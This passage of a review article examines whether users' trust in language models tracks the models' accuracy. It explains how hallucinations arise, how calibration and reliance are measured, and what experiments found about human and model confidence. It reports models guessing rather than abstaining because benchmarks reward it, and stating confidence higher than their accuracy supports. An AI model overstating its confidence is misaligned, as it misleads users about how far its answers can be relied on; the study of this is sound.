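# Does users' trust in language models track their accuracy?

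## What does it mean for trust to track accuracy, and how is it measured?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. It writes by choosing among likely continuations, one piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT let people converse with a language model. People ask them about history, medicine, law, the news and computer code, and the answers usually read as though a knowledgeable person wrote them, but some are false. A user forms a belief, often without noticing, about how likely each answer is to be right, and then acts on the answer or ignores it.

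Trust tracks accuracy when users' belief that a model's answers are correct, and the behaviour that follows from that belief, rises and falls with how often the answers are correct. Researchers have compared trust and accuracy in many settings, and their results can look contradictory, often because they measured different things as "trust" or showed participants very different shares of wrong answers.

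### Where false answers come from

Developers make a language model in two stages. During pretraining, they train it on a huge collection of text until the probabilities it assigns match the patterns there, which produces a "base model". During post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant, partly by rewarding the kinds of response that human raters prefer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that both stages push a model towards plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations.

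Kalai and colleagues base their account of pretraining on a comparison between producing statements and judging them. The judging task is to sort a set of statements, half of them true and half of them errors drawn at random from all the plausible errors. Any language model can do this by labeling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and an error if not. They prove that a model's rate of false output is at least twice its error rate at this sorting task, minus two corrections. The first is small when there are far more ways to be wrong than right. The second is small when the probabilities the model assigns match the frequencies in its training text, which pretraining aims for.

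A base model will produce falsehoods wherever nothing in its training text distinguishes true statements from false ones. Birthdays are the standard example, because no pattern connects a name with a date and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, we should expect the base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

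A program could still avoid false answers by answering from a fixed list of facts and printing "I don't know" for everything else. Kalai and colleagues attribute the rarity of such behaviour to how developers grade their models. Most benchmarks (the standard tests developers use to compare models) give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, which is more than the model would get for abstaining. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. Training on human preferences also rewards plausible inventions over honest doubt, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), because raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

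*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which introduces a questionnaire on how reliable a model seems to its users, cites a more pessimistic result, a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every input. This probably conflicts less with Kalai and colleagues than it appears to, because the two groups define hallucination differently. Xu and colleagues count any mismatch between the model's output and the true answer, which would seem to include abstaining, while Kalai and colleagues count "I don't know" as a valid response. The difference matters to users because a model that abstains leaves them uninformed, while one that guesses may mislead them.

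### What users see of a model's uncertainty

*Model confidence* is the probability that a model assigns to its own answer, which could potentially help warn users when the answer may be wrong. Researchers either read it from the model's internal scores or ask the model to state it in words. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used internal scores in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. For multiple-choice questions, they took the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D and rescaled them to add up to one. For short answers, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of "true".

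Such numbers can be quite informative. OpenAI's 2023 charts for GPT-4, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show that the base model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its rate of correct answers. The match was worse after reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that uses rewards. But chatbots do not normally display these scores, and Steyvers and colleagues point out that users have only the language of the answer to go by.

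A model's wording could in principle signal its confidence, through phrases such as "probably" or "I am not sure". Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether it does in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. They scored the wording of each step for decisiveness, D, from 0 to 1, estimated the model's internal confidence in the same step, C, and defined the step's faithfulness as 1 − |D − C|. Across seven models and five sets of problems, wording and internal confidence matched poorly, and training a model to reason did not by itself improve the match.

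Gani and colleagues found that a small model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, answered 63% of competition mathematics problems correctly, and its wording scored 0.83 for decisiveness. On a set of very hard expert questions, it answered 6% correctly, but its wording still scored 0.68, so a reader could not easily tell from the wording how far accuracy had fallen. All three of the researchers' estimates of the model's internal confidence also stayed above 0.65 on the hard questions, which suggests that the problem was partly the model's overconfidence and only partly its wording.

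Models can instead be asked to state their confidence as a number, though how well this works depends on the model. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small open models, of 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong, although simple statistical probes of their internal states can partly separate right answers from wrong ones. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports better results with other models, whose stated confidence was useful without extra training, but rewording the request changed the scores enough to reverse decisions that depended on a cut-off. It also warns that displaying a confidence score can itself give users false reassurance, particularly when they ask about subjects on which nobody has tested the scores.

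### Stated trust, human confidence and reliance

Studies of trust in AI measure at least three different things, and a finding about one of them need not hold for the others.

*Stated trust* is what people report on a questionnaire. For example, *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) asked participants how far they agreed, on a seven-point scale, with statements such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy." It uses the definition from Lee and See's (2004) work on automation, in which trust is an attitude, an expectation that an agent will help someone reach a goal in an uncertain situation. Stated trust and accuracy have no common unit, so if a model is right 86% of the time, nobody can say whether an average trust rating of 4.4 out of 7 is too high or too low.

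*Human confidence* is the probability a user gives that a model's answer is correct. Because it is a probability, researchers can compare it with the share of answers that are correct. A user who gives 80% to each of a hundred answers expects about eighty of them to be right. *Overtrust* is human confidence above the model's accuracy, and *undertrust* is human confidence below it.

*Reliance* means acting on a model's answer, which is different from saying that one trusts it. A programmer who pastes suggested code into her project relies on it, even if she would say on a questionnaire that she doesn't trust it. *Overreliance* is accepting a wrong answer, and *underreliance* is rejecting a correct one. *Appropriate reliance* is accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones.

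Trust in an adviser is different from reliance on their advice. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a client who does not trust a bank adviser but follows the advice anyway, as the best option available. A person can also trust an adviser in general but decide that a particular piece of advice is wrong. In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a program. When the program also highlighted the words its verdict was based on, participants who had started out wrong took its correct advice 39% of the time, compared with 30% without highlighting. Stated trust hardly changed (4.40 with highlighting, 4.45 without).

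*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a similar result. People who said they would rely on the system did follow its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.43, so what they said explained only about 18% of the variation in what they did. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on human decisions with AI advice and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on the right advice. This seems correct, and it is a reason to doubt any survey that treats a rise or fall in stated trust as evidence of better or worse judgement.

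Human confidence and reliance are more closely related, but they can also differ. A user who thinks an answer is 60% likely to be right may still act on it if a mistake would matter little or if checking would take an hour. Overreliance in a particular case also does not prove overtrust. Suppose a user knows that a model is right nine times in ten, cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and accepts them all. She will accept a wrong answer one time in ten, even though she never overestimated the model's accuracy.

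### Between answers, between tasks and over time

Trust can also track accuracy at different levels. The finest level is the single answer, where trust tracks accuracy if a user believes right answers more than wrong ones. When the chatbot cites sources, this depends partly on whether the user notices a lack of *citation support*, meaning that the cited source doesn't say what the answer attributes to it.

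At a coarser level, a user may know which tasks a model does well, or which of two models is better. This knowledge is useful even to someone who cannot judge individual answers. A person might rightly expect a chatbot to do better on the French Revolution than on the history of her village, without knowing which of its statements about the village are false. Conversely, an expert can spot wrong answers in her field but badly misjudge how often the model gives them.

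Both users' trust and models' accuracy can change over time. How well users learn from experience depends a good deal on whether they get *ground-truth feedback*, meaning that they are told the correct answer after they have decided. Most chatbot conversations end without any. The models also change. Stanford researchers who tracked the known weaknesses of language models found that nearly half of them disappeared, on average 16 months after a scientific paper first described them, according to Губайловский's article *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* in the Russian magazine TechInsider. The newest models, for instance, almost never cite papers that do not exist. A user who had good reason to distrust a chatbot's references two years ago may now distrust them too much if her view has not changed. A published finding about trust therefore applies to a particular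 model at a particular date.

### Measuring confidence

Two measures do most of the work when participants have put a probability on each answer. They capture different abilities.

*Calibration* is the agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers to which a user gives 80%, 80% should turn out correct. The usual measure of failure is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Sort the answers into bins by confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), find the average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and average the differences, weighting each bin by its size:

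ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |cₘ − aₘ|

Here N is the number of answers, nₘ is the number in bin m, cₘ is the average confidence in that bin, and aₘ is the share of its answers that are correct. An error of zero is perfect. The formula ignores the sign of each difference, so one has to look at the bins to see whether users trusted too much or too little. Steyvers and colleagues calculated the error for whole groups because each participant rated only 40 answers. Pooling can make the error look smaller, since one person's excess trust can cancel out another's lack of trust.

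*Discrimination* is giving higher confidence to correct answers than to incorrect ones. Its usual measure is the *area under the curve*, or AUC. The name comes from a graph, but there is a simpler way to understand it. Pair every correct answer with every incorrect one, and count how often the correct answer of the pair got the higher confidence:

AUC = (W + ½T) / (R × F)

R is the number of correct answers and F the number of false ones, so there are R × F pairs of one correct and one false answer. W counts the pairs in which the correct answer got the higher confidence, and T counts the ties. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and guessing would produce 0.5. The formula that Steyvers and colleagues print leaves out the half point for ties, so taken literally it would give anyone who rates every answer the same a score of zero instead of 0.5.

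A user can have one of the two abilities without the other. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are right. User A gives every answer a 90% chance of being right. User B gives each right answer a 70% chance and each wrong answer a 40% chance.

All of User A's ratings fall into one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, so her calibration error is 0. All 90 × 10 = 900 pairs are ties, so her AUC is 450 / 900 = 0.5. Her ratings match the model's overall accuracy but don't distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

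User B has two bins. Every answer she rated at 70% is right, a difference of 0.30, and every answer she rated at 40% is wrong, a difference of 0.40. Her calibration error is 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.31, which is poor. Her average confidence is 67% and the model is right 90% of the time, so she undertrusts it by a wide margin. But her ratings separate all the errors from the right answers. In all 900 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, she rated the right one higher, so her AUC is 1.

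Which user does better depends on how confident they must be before accepting an answer. If both accept any answer they think is more likely right than wrong, User B accepts only the 90 correct answers, while User A accepts all 100, including the ten errors. If the stakes are higher and both accept only answers they think are at least 80% likely to be right, User B rejects everything, including the 90 correct answers, and User A again accepts everything. User B's problem is easier to fix. If she learned how often the answers she rated 70 and 40 were right, she could judge every answer correctly. The same kind of feedback wouldn't help User A, because her ratings don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

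Researchers can apply the same two measures to the model's confidence in the same answers. The *calibration gap* is the difference between how well human confidence and model confidence match the model's accuracy. The *discrimination gap* is the difference between how well they distinguish correct from incorrect answers. Steyvers and colleagues introduced both terms in an experiment that compared users' confidence ratings with the models' own confidence scores. A large gap means that the model's confidence contained useful information about its errors that did not reach the user. A small gap is harder to interpret because it can also occur when human and model confidence are equally poor guides to accuracy.

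### Measuring reliance

Many studies measure trust by whether users accept a model's answers, rather than by asking users for a probability that the answers are correct. The simplest adequate summary of this behavior is two rates, the share of correct answers that users accept and the share of incorrect answers that they accept. Ideally, these would be 100% and 0%. If the two rates are equal, users are not distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, however often they accept answers overall.

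A single number cannot show whether trust tracks accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates this with a task that has two possible answers, a program that is right two-thirds of the time, and people who follow its advice two-thirds of the time. With that same amount of reliance, people could be correct 100% of the time if they follow all of the right advice and none of the wrong advice, or 33% of the time if they follow all of the wrong advice and reject half of the right advice. The total share of good decisions, which some papers report as "appropriate reliance", is also not enough, because it rises whenever people follow more advice from a program that is usually right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised this share by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but participants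 were no better at overriding bad advice, which they did 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them.

Acceptance has a further weakness as evidence. If a user already believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia and the chatbot agrees, her acceptance of the answer shows nothing about her trust in the chatbot. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people answer first, then see the advice, then answer again. With each of the three steps either right or wrong there are eight possible sequences, and Schemmer and colleagues discard the four in which the person and the program agreed from the start. Two measures describe the rest. *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) covers the cases in which the person needed help and the program could give it:

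RAIR = (cases in which the user was wrong, the advice was right and the user switched to it) / (all cases in which the user was wrong and the advice was right)

*Relative self-reliance* (RSR) covers the cases in which the program could only do damage:

RSR = (cases in which the user was right, the advice was wrong and the user held firm) / (all cases in which the user was right and the advice was wrong)

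RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1, where 1 is ideal, and they have to be read together. In the hotel-review experiment, participants who saw no highlighted words had an RSR of 72%, which Schemmer and colleagues take as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice and rely on themselves. But an RSR of 72% means that they switched to wrong advice in 28% of cases, and their RAIR was 30%, which means that they switched to right advice in only 30%. On this evidence, they mostly kept their own answers and barely distinguished right advice from wrong. With highlighting, participants switched to right advice in 39% of cases and to wrong advice in 31%. This looks like the beginning of real discrimination, but the statistical support for the change is weak.

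Studies also calculate overreliance with different denominators, so their rates may not be directly comparable. Suppose a user disagrees with a program 100 times on yes-or-no questions. The program is right in 60 cases and the user in 40, but she wrongly accepts the program's answer in 10 of those 40. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) divides those 10 cases by the 40 in which the advice was wrong, which gives 25%. Raees and Papangelis, in the appendix to their review, divide by all 100 disagreements, which gives 10%.

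Some experiments don't ask participants for an answer before showing them advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) shows how to estimate acceptance in these experiments from a control group that worked without advice. If 40% of the control group disagree with the program about a case, but only 30% of those who saw its advice do, then the advice persuaded a quarter of the people who would otherwise have disagreed.

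For numerical estimates, such as a price or a population, there is a graded measure called *weight of advice*:

WOA = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Weight of advice is how far a user moves from her first guess toward the chatbot's answer, as a fraction of the gap between them. A user who guesses 100, hears 200 from the chatbot and settles on 150 has a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully. The ratio becomes unstable when the advice and the first guess are close, so researchers usually adjust it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), for example, drops cases where the two differ by less than five units and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Weight of advice measures only influence, so the user who moved to 150 has a weight of 0.5 whether the true figure was 110, in which case she relied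 on the chatbot far too much, or 190, in which case she relied on it too little.

All the measures that start from a person's own first answer fit some uses of chatbots less well, because people often turn to a chatbot when they have no answer of their own. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had people decide before they saw the advice, and many of the programs were classifiers that sorted reviews, images or loan applications. When people have no first answer, plain acceptance rates or confidence ratings come closer to the real situation.

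### How the error rate changes what a study shows

A study's *error rate* is the share of wrong answers among those its participants saw. Researchers set this rate, and they tend to make it high. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave each participant eight difficult problems in mathematics, physics or chemistry, along with a model's answers. They chose the problems so that four of the answers were right and four were wrong. One group of 25 people also read an explanation that argued for each answer. This group accepted about 75% of the correct answers and 58% of the incorrect ones.

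One measure is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which Palod and colleagues call "false trust" and measured at 43.9%. For example, suppose users see 1,000 answers, half of them wrong, and accept 375 of the correct ones and 290 of the wrong ones. Then 290 of the 665 accepted answers, or about 44%, are wrong. The figure is alarming and easy to mistake for a rate that applies to everyday chatbot use.

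Now suppose the same users see 1,000 answers of which 5% are wrong, and they still accept 75% of correct answers and 58% of wrong ones. They accept about 713 of the 950 correct answers and 29 of the 50 wrong ones, so about 4% of the answers they accept are wrong. This percentage has changed only because the share of wrong answers they see has changed, and the users are no more discerning than before.

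| Answers that are wrong | Accepted answers that are wrong | Rejected answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44% | 37% |
| 20% | 16% | 70% |
| 5% | 4% | 92% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 98% |

These users accept wrong answers 58/75, or 0.77, times as readily as right ones. In the middle column, the odds that an accepted answer is wrong are therefore 0.77 times the odds for all answers, which makes acceptance a weak filter at any error rate. The last column shows that as models improve, a user with fixed habits accepts fewer wrong answers but rejects more right ones for each wrong one she catches. At an error rate of 5%, more than nine in ten of her rejections are mistakes.

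Researchers have good reason to show participants so many wrong answers. Palod and colleagues point out that if a model is nearly perfect, people who trust every answer are right most of the time, and all kinds of explanation look equally good. Also, with an error rate of 5% and eight questions, about two in three participants would never see a wrong answer, so the experiment could not show how they respond to one. Schemmer and colleagues used a program that was 86% accurate but picked the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, which left between 37% and 50% of the answers wrong. In *Adjust for Trust*, the simulated assistants were right 71% and 64% of the time.

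Such designs work well for testing whether people can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The two acceptance rates and the AUC do not depend directly on the error rate, because the acceptance rates are calculated separately for correct and incorrect answers and the AUC compares pairs of them. Calibration and the share of accepted answers that are wrong do depend heavily on it. For example, a user who gives every answer an 80% chance of being correct overtrusts the model by 30 percentage points in a laboratory where half the answers are wrong, but undertrusts it by 15 points at home if the model is right 95% of the time. If participants bring expectations from daily use to the laboratory, an experiment with many errors will make them look credulous, partly because of the error rate the experimenter chose.

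The table estimates harm by combining the acceptance rates from an experiment with the error rate of everyday answers. It is only an illustration, because acceptance rates may be different in everyday use. People who almost never meet an error may stop looking for one, which would raise their acceptance of wrong answers above 58%. On the other hand, participants in these experiments faced problems chosen to be beyond them, while in ordinary life people sometimes know the subject and can look things up, so they may accept fewer wrong answers. The errors may differ too, if better models make fewer blunders and the mistakes that remain are harder to see.

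The share of wrong answers that users accept also does not measure harm. If 5% of answers are wrong and users accept 58% of those, they accept 29,000 wrong answers for every million answers they receive. The harm these cause depends greatly on whether they concern a film's release date or a drug's dose.

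## Does people's confidence in an answer match its chance of being right?

The most direct evidence, from Steyvers and colleagues, suggests that people's confidence in an answer is a poor match for its chance of being right. In their experiments, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, 301 people estimated the chance that a model's answers were correct. The models they used are now old. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from high-school to professional level. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered trivia questions in a word or two.

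### What people infer from an explanation

For each answer, participants read the question and the model's explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. They had only this text and their own knowledge, which was usually limited. People without special training get about 35% of similar multiple-choice questions right, compared with 25% from guessing. In the first experiment, 122 participants read default explanations, which a model writes when simply asked to explain its answer.

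| Model and questions | AUC, people | AUC, model | Calibration error, people | Calibration error, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.264 | 0.104 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.602 | 0.746 | 0.291 | 0.154 |
| GPT-4o-mini, trivia | 0.592 | 0.781 | 0.165 | 0.141 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal confidence scores were a fairly good guide to which answers were right, but the explanations conveyed little of that information. People who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly did about as badly as everyone else (0.600 against 0.579 with GPT-3.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance).

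Whether people trusted the models too much or too little depended on the type of question. On multiple-choice questions, they mostly trusted the models too much. Based on the separate overconfidence figure that Steyvers and colleagues report, overtrust made up at least 83% of people's calibration error with GPT-3.5 and at least 79% with PaLM2. The models were also overconfident on these questions. On trivia, GPT-4o-mini was underconfident. By the same calculation, overtrust made up at least 51% of people's error there, so up to half of the error may have come from answers that people trusted too little.

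The small calibration gap on trivia (0.165 against 0.141) is misleading because the model's confidence was nearly always too low, while people's was often too high. The discrimination gap on trivia, at 0.19, was the widest of the three.

### How wording and length change confidence

In the second experiment, the other 179 participants read explanations that the researchers had altered in two ways. The researchers told the model to write that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", whatever its real confidence, and they varied the length. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest kind gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

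With all three models, people's confidence rose at each step as the wording went from "not sure" to "somewhat sure" to "sure". People were also more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in bare statements. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the analysis favoured no difference between the two.

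Steyvers and colleagues suggest that participants read the explanations shallowly and took length as a sign of quality, as people do in persuasion studies. That is plausible, though the experiment did not measure how closely they read. A second reason is that models can argue for almost anything. When GPT-3.5 correctly answered a physics question about two colliding carts, it wrote one fluent paragraph on why it was sure and another on why it was not. A reader who can't check the physics learns little from either, and explanations can be just as fluent when the answer is wrong.

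People respond to wording, so a model might help them by sounding unsure when its internal confidence is low. Steyvers and colleagues tested this by simulation. They used two cut-offs to divide the answers into low, medium and high model confidence, and kept only the ratings of answers whose wording happened to match that level. Among these ratings, people's AUC was 0.694 for GPT-3.5, 0.652 for PaLM2 and 0.689 for GPT-4o-mini, which closes between a third and two-thirds of the discrimination gap. Their calibration error fell to 0.150, 0.225 and 0.111 respectively. The figure for GPT-4o-mini, which was tested on trivia, was lower than the model's own error of 0.141.

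These figures probably overstate the method's benefit somewhat, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all possible cut-offs, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.649 and the calibration error was 0.203, both still better than with the default explanations. A further experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure, gave similar results. The improvement is likely real, but no participant used a model whose wording consistently followed its confidence, so we don't know whether people would learn to rely on such wording or stop noticing it.

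Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants judge the model's answers, but it did not make their own answers more accurate. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose an answer after reading the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. We should expect this from people with no knowledge of their own. If the model's answer has a 40% chance of being right, the other three options average 20% each, so the model's answer is still the best guess. Knowing that an answer is doubtful mainly helps people who can look it up, ask an expert or leave the question open.

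### Would the result hold with ordinary questions and newer models?

Steyvers and colleagues selected questions that were harder than usual, which matters a lot for the claim that people overtrust language models. GPT-4o-mini answered 85% of the original 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. A group's average confidence cannot differ from the model's accuracy by more than the calibration error, which was 16.5 points, so participants' average confidence in the trivia answers was at most about 80%. If they had given the same ratings to an ordinary sample of trivia answers, they would have underestimated the model.

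The evidence of overtrust is stronger for multiple-choice questions. By a similar calculation, participants' average confidence was at least about 70% for GPT-3.5 and 64% for PaLM2, but these models answered 63% and 51% of the full MMLU correctly.

The mix of questions also affects discrimination. GPT-4o-mini's own AUC was 0.85 on the full trivia sample and 0.78 on the selected one, which had fewer easy questions. People's AUC might be higher on ordinary questions, because they more often know something about the subject. The trivia participants were also told not to look anything up, while real users can.

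Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a model from 2025 or 2026. If people's ratings stayed the same while models improved, overtrust would shrink and eventually turn into undertrust. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people who searched for information with a chatbot, offers a hint of this. When the chatbot was right, participants who thought a question was hard for it were much more likely to reject its answer and get the question wrong.

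Some of readers' confidence in an answer may also come from what they believed about machines before they read the explanation. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, report seven experiments in which people watched a person and a machine make choices, mostly about faint visual patterns, and rated how confident each seemed. They rated the machine as more confident even when it behaved identically to the person, and the effect depended on what they believed about its abilities. However, the machines were robots and algorithms rather than chatbots, and seeming confident is not the same as being right.

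### Confidence in other languages

All of Steyvers and colleagues' participants were native English speakers. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied how models word their confidence in five languages and how people respond in four. They had GPT-4o and two of Meta's open Llama 3.1 models answer 7,494 MMLU questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, with a phrase of certainty or doubt in each answer. When GPT-4o used strong phrases such as "I am 100% sure", it was wrong 11% of the time in English, about 15% to 16% in French, German and Japanese, and 18% in Mandarin.

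Those error rates are high for phrases that claim near-certainty. But GPT-4o's overall error rate was higher, at 19% in English and 24% in Mandarin, so its answers were somewhat more likely to be right when it used strong phrases. The smaller Llama model was barely more accurate when it sounded certain. In English, it was wrong in 38% of those answers and 41% of all answers.

Rathi and colleagues then recruited bilingual speakers, 45 for each pairing of English with French, German or Japanese. The participants saw hard geography questions with only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up. They relied on strongly worded openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They were also more willing to rely on hedged openings in Japanese than in English. This fits Japanese usage,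 in which "I think" is often said out of politeness. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese (59% of its phrases were weak, against 4% in English), so a user who discounts those hedges may miss most of the warning that an answer could be wrong.

Rathi and colleagues estimate the danger by multiplying how often people rely on strong wording by how often strongly worded answers are wrong. For GPT-4o this gives 7% in English and 12% in Japanese. I would be cautious about reading these numbers as rates of actual mistakes, since the reliance figures come from geography questions without answers and the error rates from a different set of questions.

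The product also assumes that people accept right and wrong answers equally often when the wording is the same. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that people can rely on the same phrase to different degrees in different languages. Most everyday answers contain no such phrase, and earlier work that Rathi and colleagues cite found that people rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones.

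### How good is the model's own confidence?

Matching a model's wording to its confidence can help only if that confidence reliably indicates whether its answers are right. How reliable it is depends on the model and on the method used to measure confidence.

Other models besides GPT-4 have also lost calibration during post-training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and chatbot versions of six open models on MMLU. The chatbot versions were more accurate, but their calibration error was 0.16 higher on average. The researchers then showed each model a question with a possible answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as a suggestion from the user. Models' confidence in the same answer was 16 to 27 percentage points higher,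 depending on the method, when it appeared as their own.

This fits a conjecture by Steyvers and colleagues that once a model has given an answer, it tends to continue with text that supports it. It also suggests presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence score. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that this reduced overconfidence without retraining.

Users can ask a chatbot how sure it is, and *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested how well the reply predicts whether the answer is right. In four models, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 4, confidence stated as a number had an AUC of 0.51 to 0.68, while internal probabilities reached 0.62 to 0.80. Stated confidence seems to separate right answers from wrong ones about as poorly as people did when they read explanations in the study by Steyvers and colleagues,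 though the comparison is rough because the questions differed.

Kumaran later showed each model its answer again and had it choose between giving the answer to a user and replying "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. High confidence may therefore mean mainly that the model will choose to give its answer. How well confidence predicts accuracy also depends on when researchers ask for it. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the AUC of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics was 0.50 when they asked before it solved a problem and 0.79 when they asked afterwards.

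*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared how well chatbots and people judged their own answers on the same tasks, from predicting American football results to recognising sketches. Chatbots had a smaller calibration error than people in 13 of 24 comparisons and a larger one in seven. On 22 trivia questions in early 2025, GPT-4o got 13.8 right on average and afterwards estimated 17.2, while Gemini 1.5 Flash got 9.8 right and estimated 16.5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet underestimated its score, with 16.2 right and an estimate of 15.1. The chatbots' AUCs on these questions ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, compared with 0.50 for people.

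After doing a task, Claude 3.5 Haiku improved its estimates in both of the studies that included it, while people clearly improved theirs in only one of three. These results are more mixed than Bittel reports in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a Carnegie Mellon University summary of the studies, which says that only the humans adjusted their expectations.

Newer models do better, though unevenly. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to answer 200 multiple-choice questions and state the probability that each answer was right. They scored the replies with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, and Claude Opus 4.6 was, if anything, underconfident. Five models scored worse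 than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25%. One of these, the recent but small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

The Brier score also rewards accuracy, which makes the best results look a little better than they are. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so stating 82.7% confidence for every answer would have scored 0.143. The confidence it actually gave scored 28% better. The one human tester was right 70.5% of the time and scored 0.105, which is 50% better than the 0.208 from stating 70.5% for every answer. The tester seems to have known fairly well which answers were guesses, but one person is a small sample.

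Good calibration on exam questions may not carry over to harder work. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. Its probabilities were useful for deciding which problems to try first but badly wrong as estimates of how often it would succeed.

Models also commonly have the opposite problem, where their confidence is well calibrated but separates right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. In an example from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), such a model would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. This limits what honest wording can achieve, because even a user who understood the model's confidence perfectly would have to reject as many correct answers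 to reach the same error rate.

When a model's stated confidence is unreliable, showing it to users can also do harm by raising their confidence more than their accuracy. In an experiment with 1,364 participants, *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) measured people's accuracy and their confidence in their own answers before and after they saw a model's answer. Seeing the model's answer raised accuracy by 6 percentage points and confidence by 11. When participants also saw the model's stated confidence, accuracy rose by 7.5 points and confidence by 16.

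## Can users tell a correct answer from an incorrect one?

People who cannot check an answer themselves are usually only slightly better than chance at telling whether it is right, as confidence ratings in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues showed. Three sets of experiments from 2026 instead recorded which answers people accepted or adopted. Much of the difference in their results seems to come from how far participants could work out the answer themselves.

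### Judging an answer by its explanation

Palod and colleagues wanted participants who could follow an explanation but not solve the problem themselves. They recruited high-school graduates and gave each eight problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement, plus a base payment of $3.

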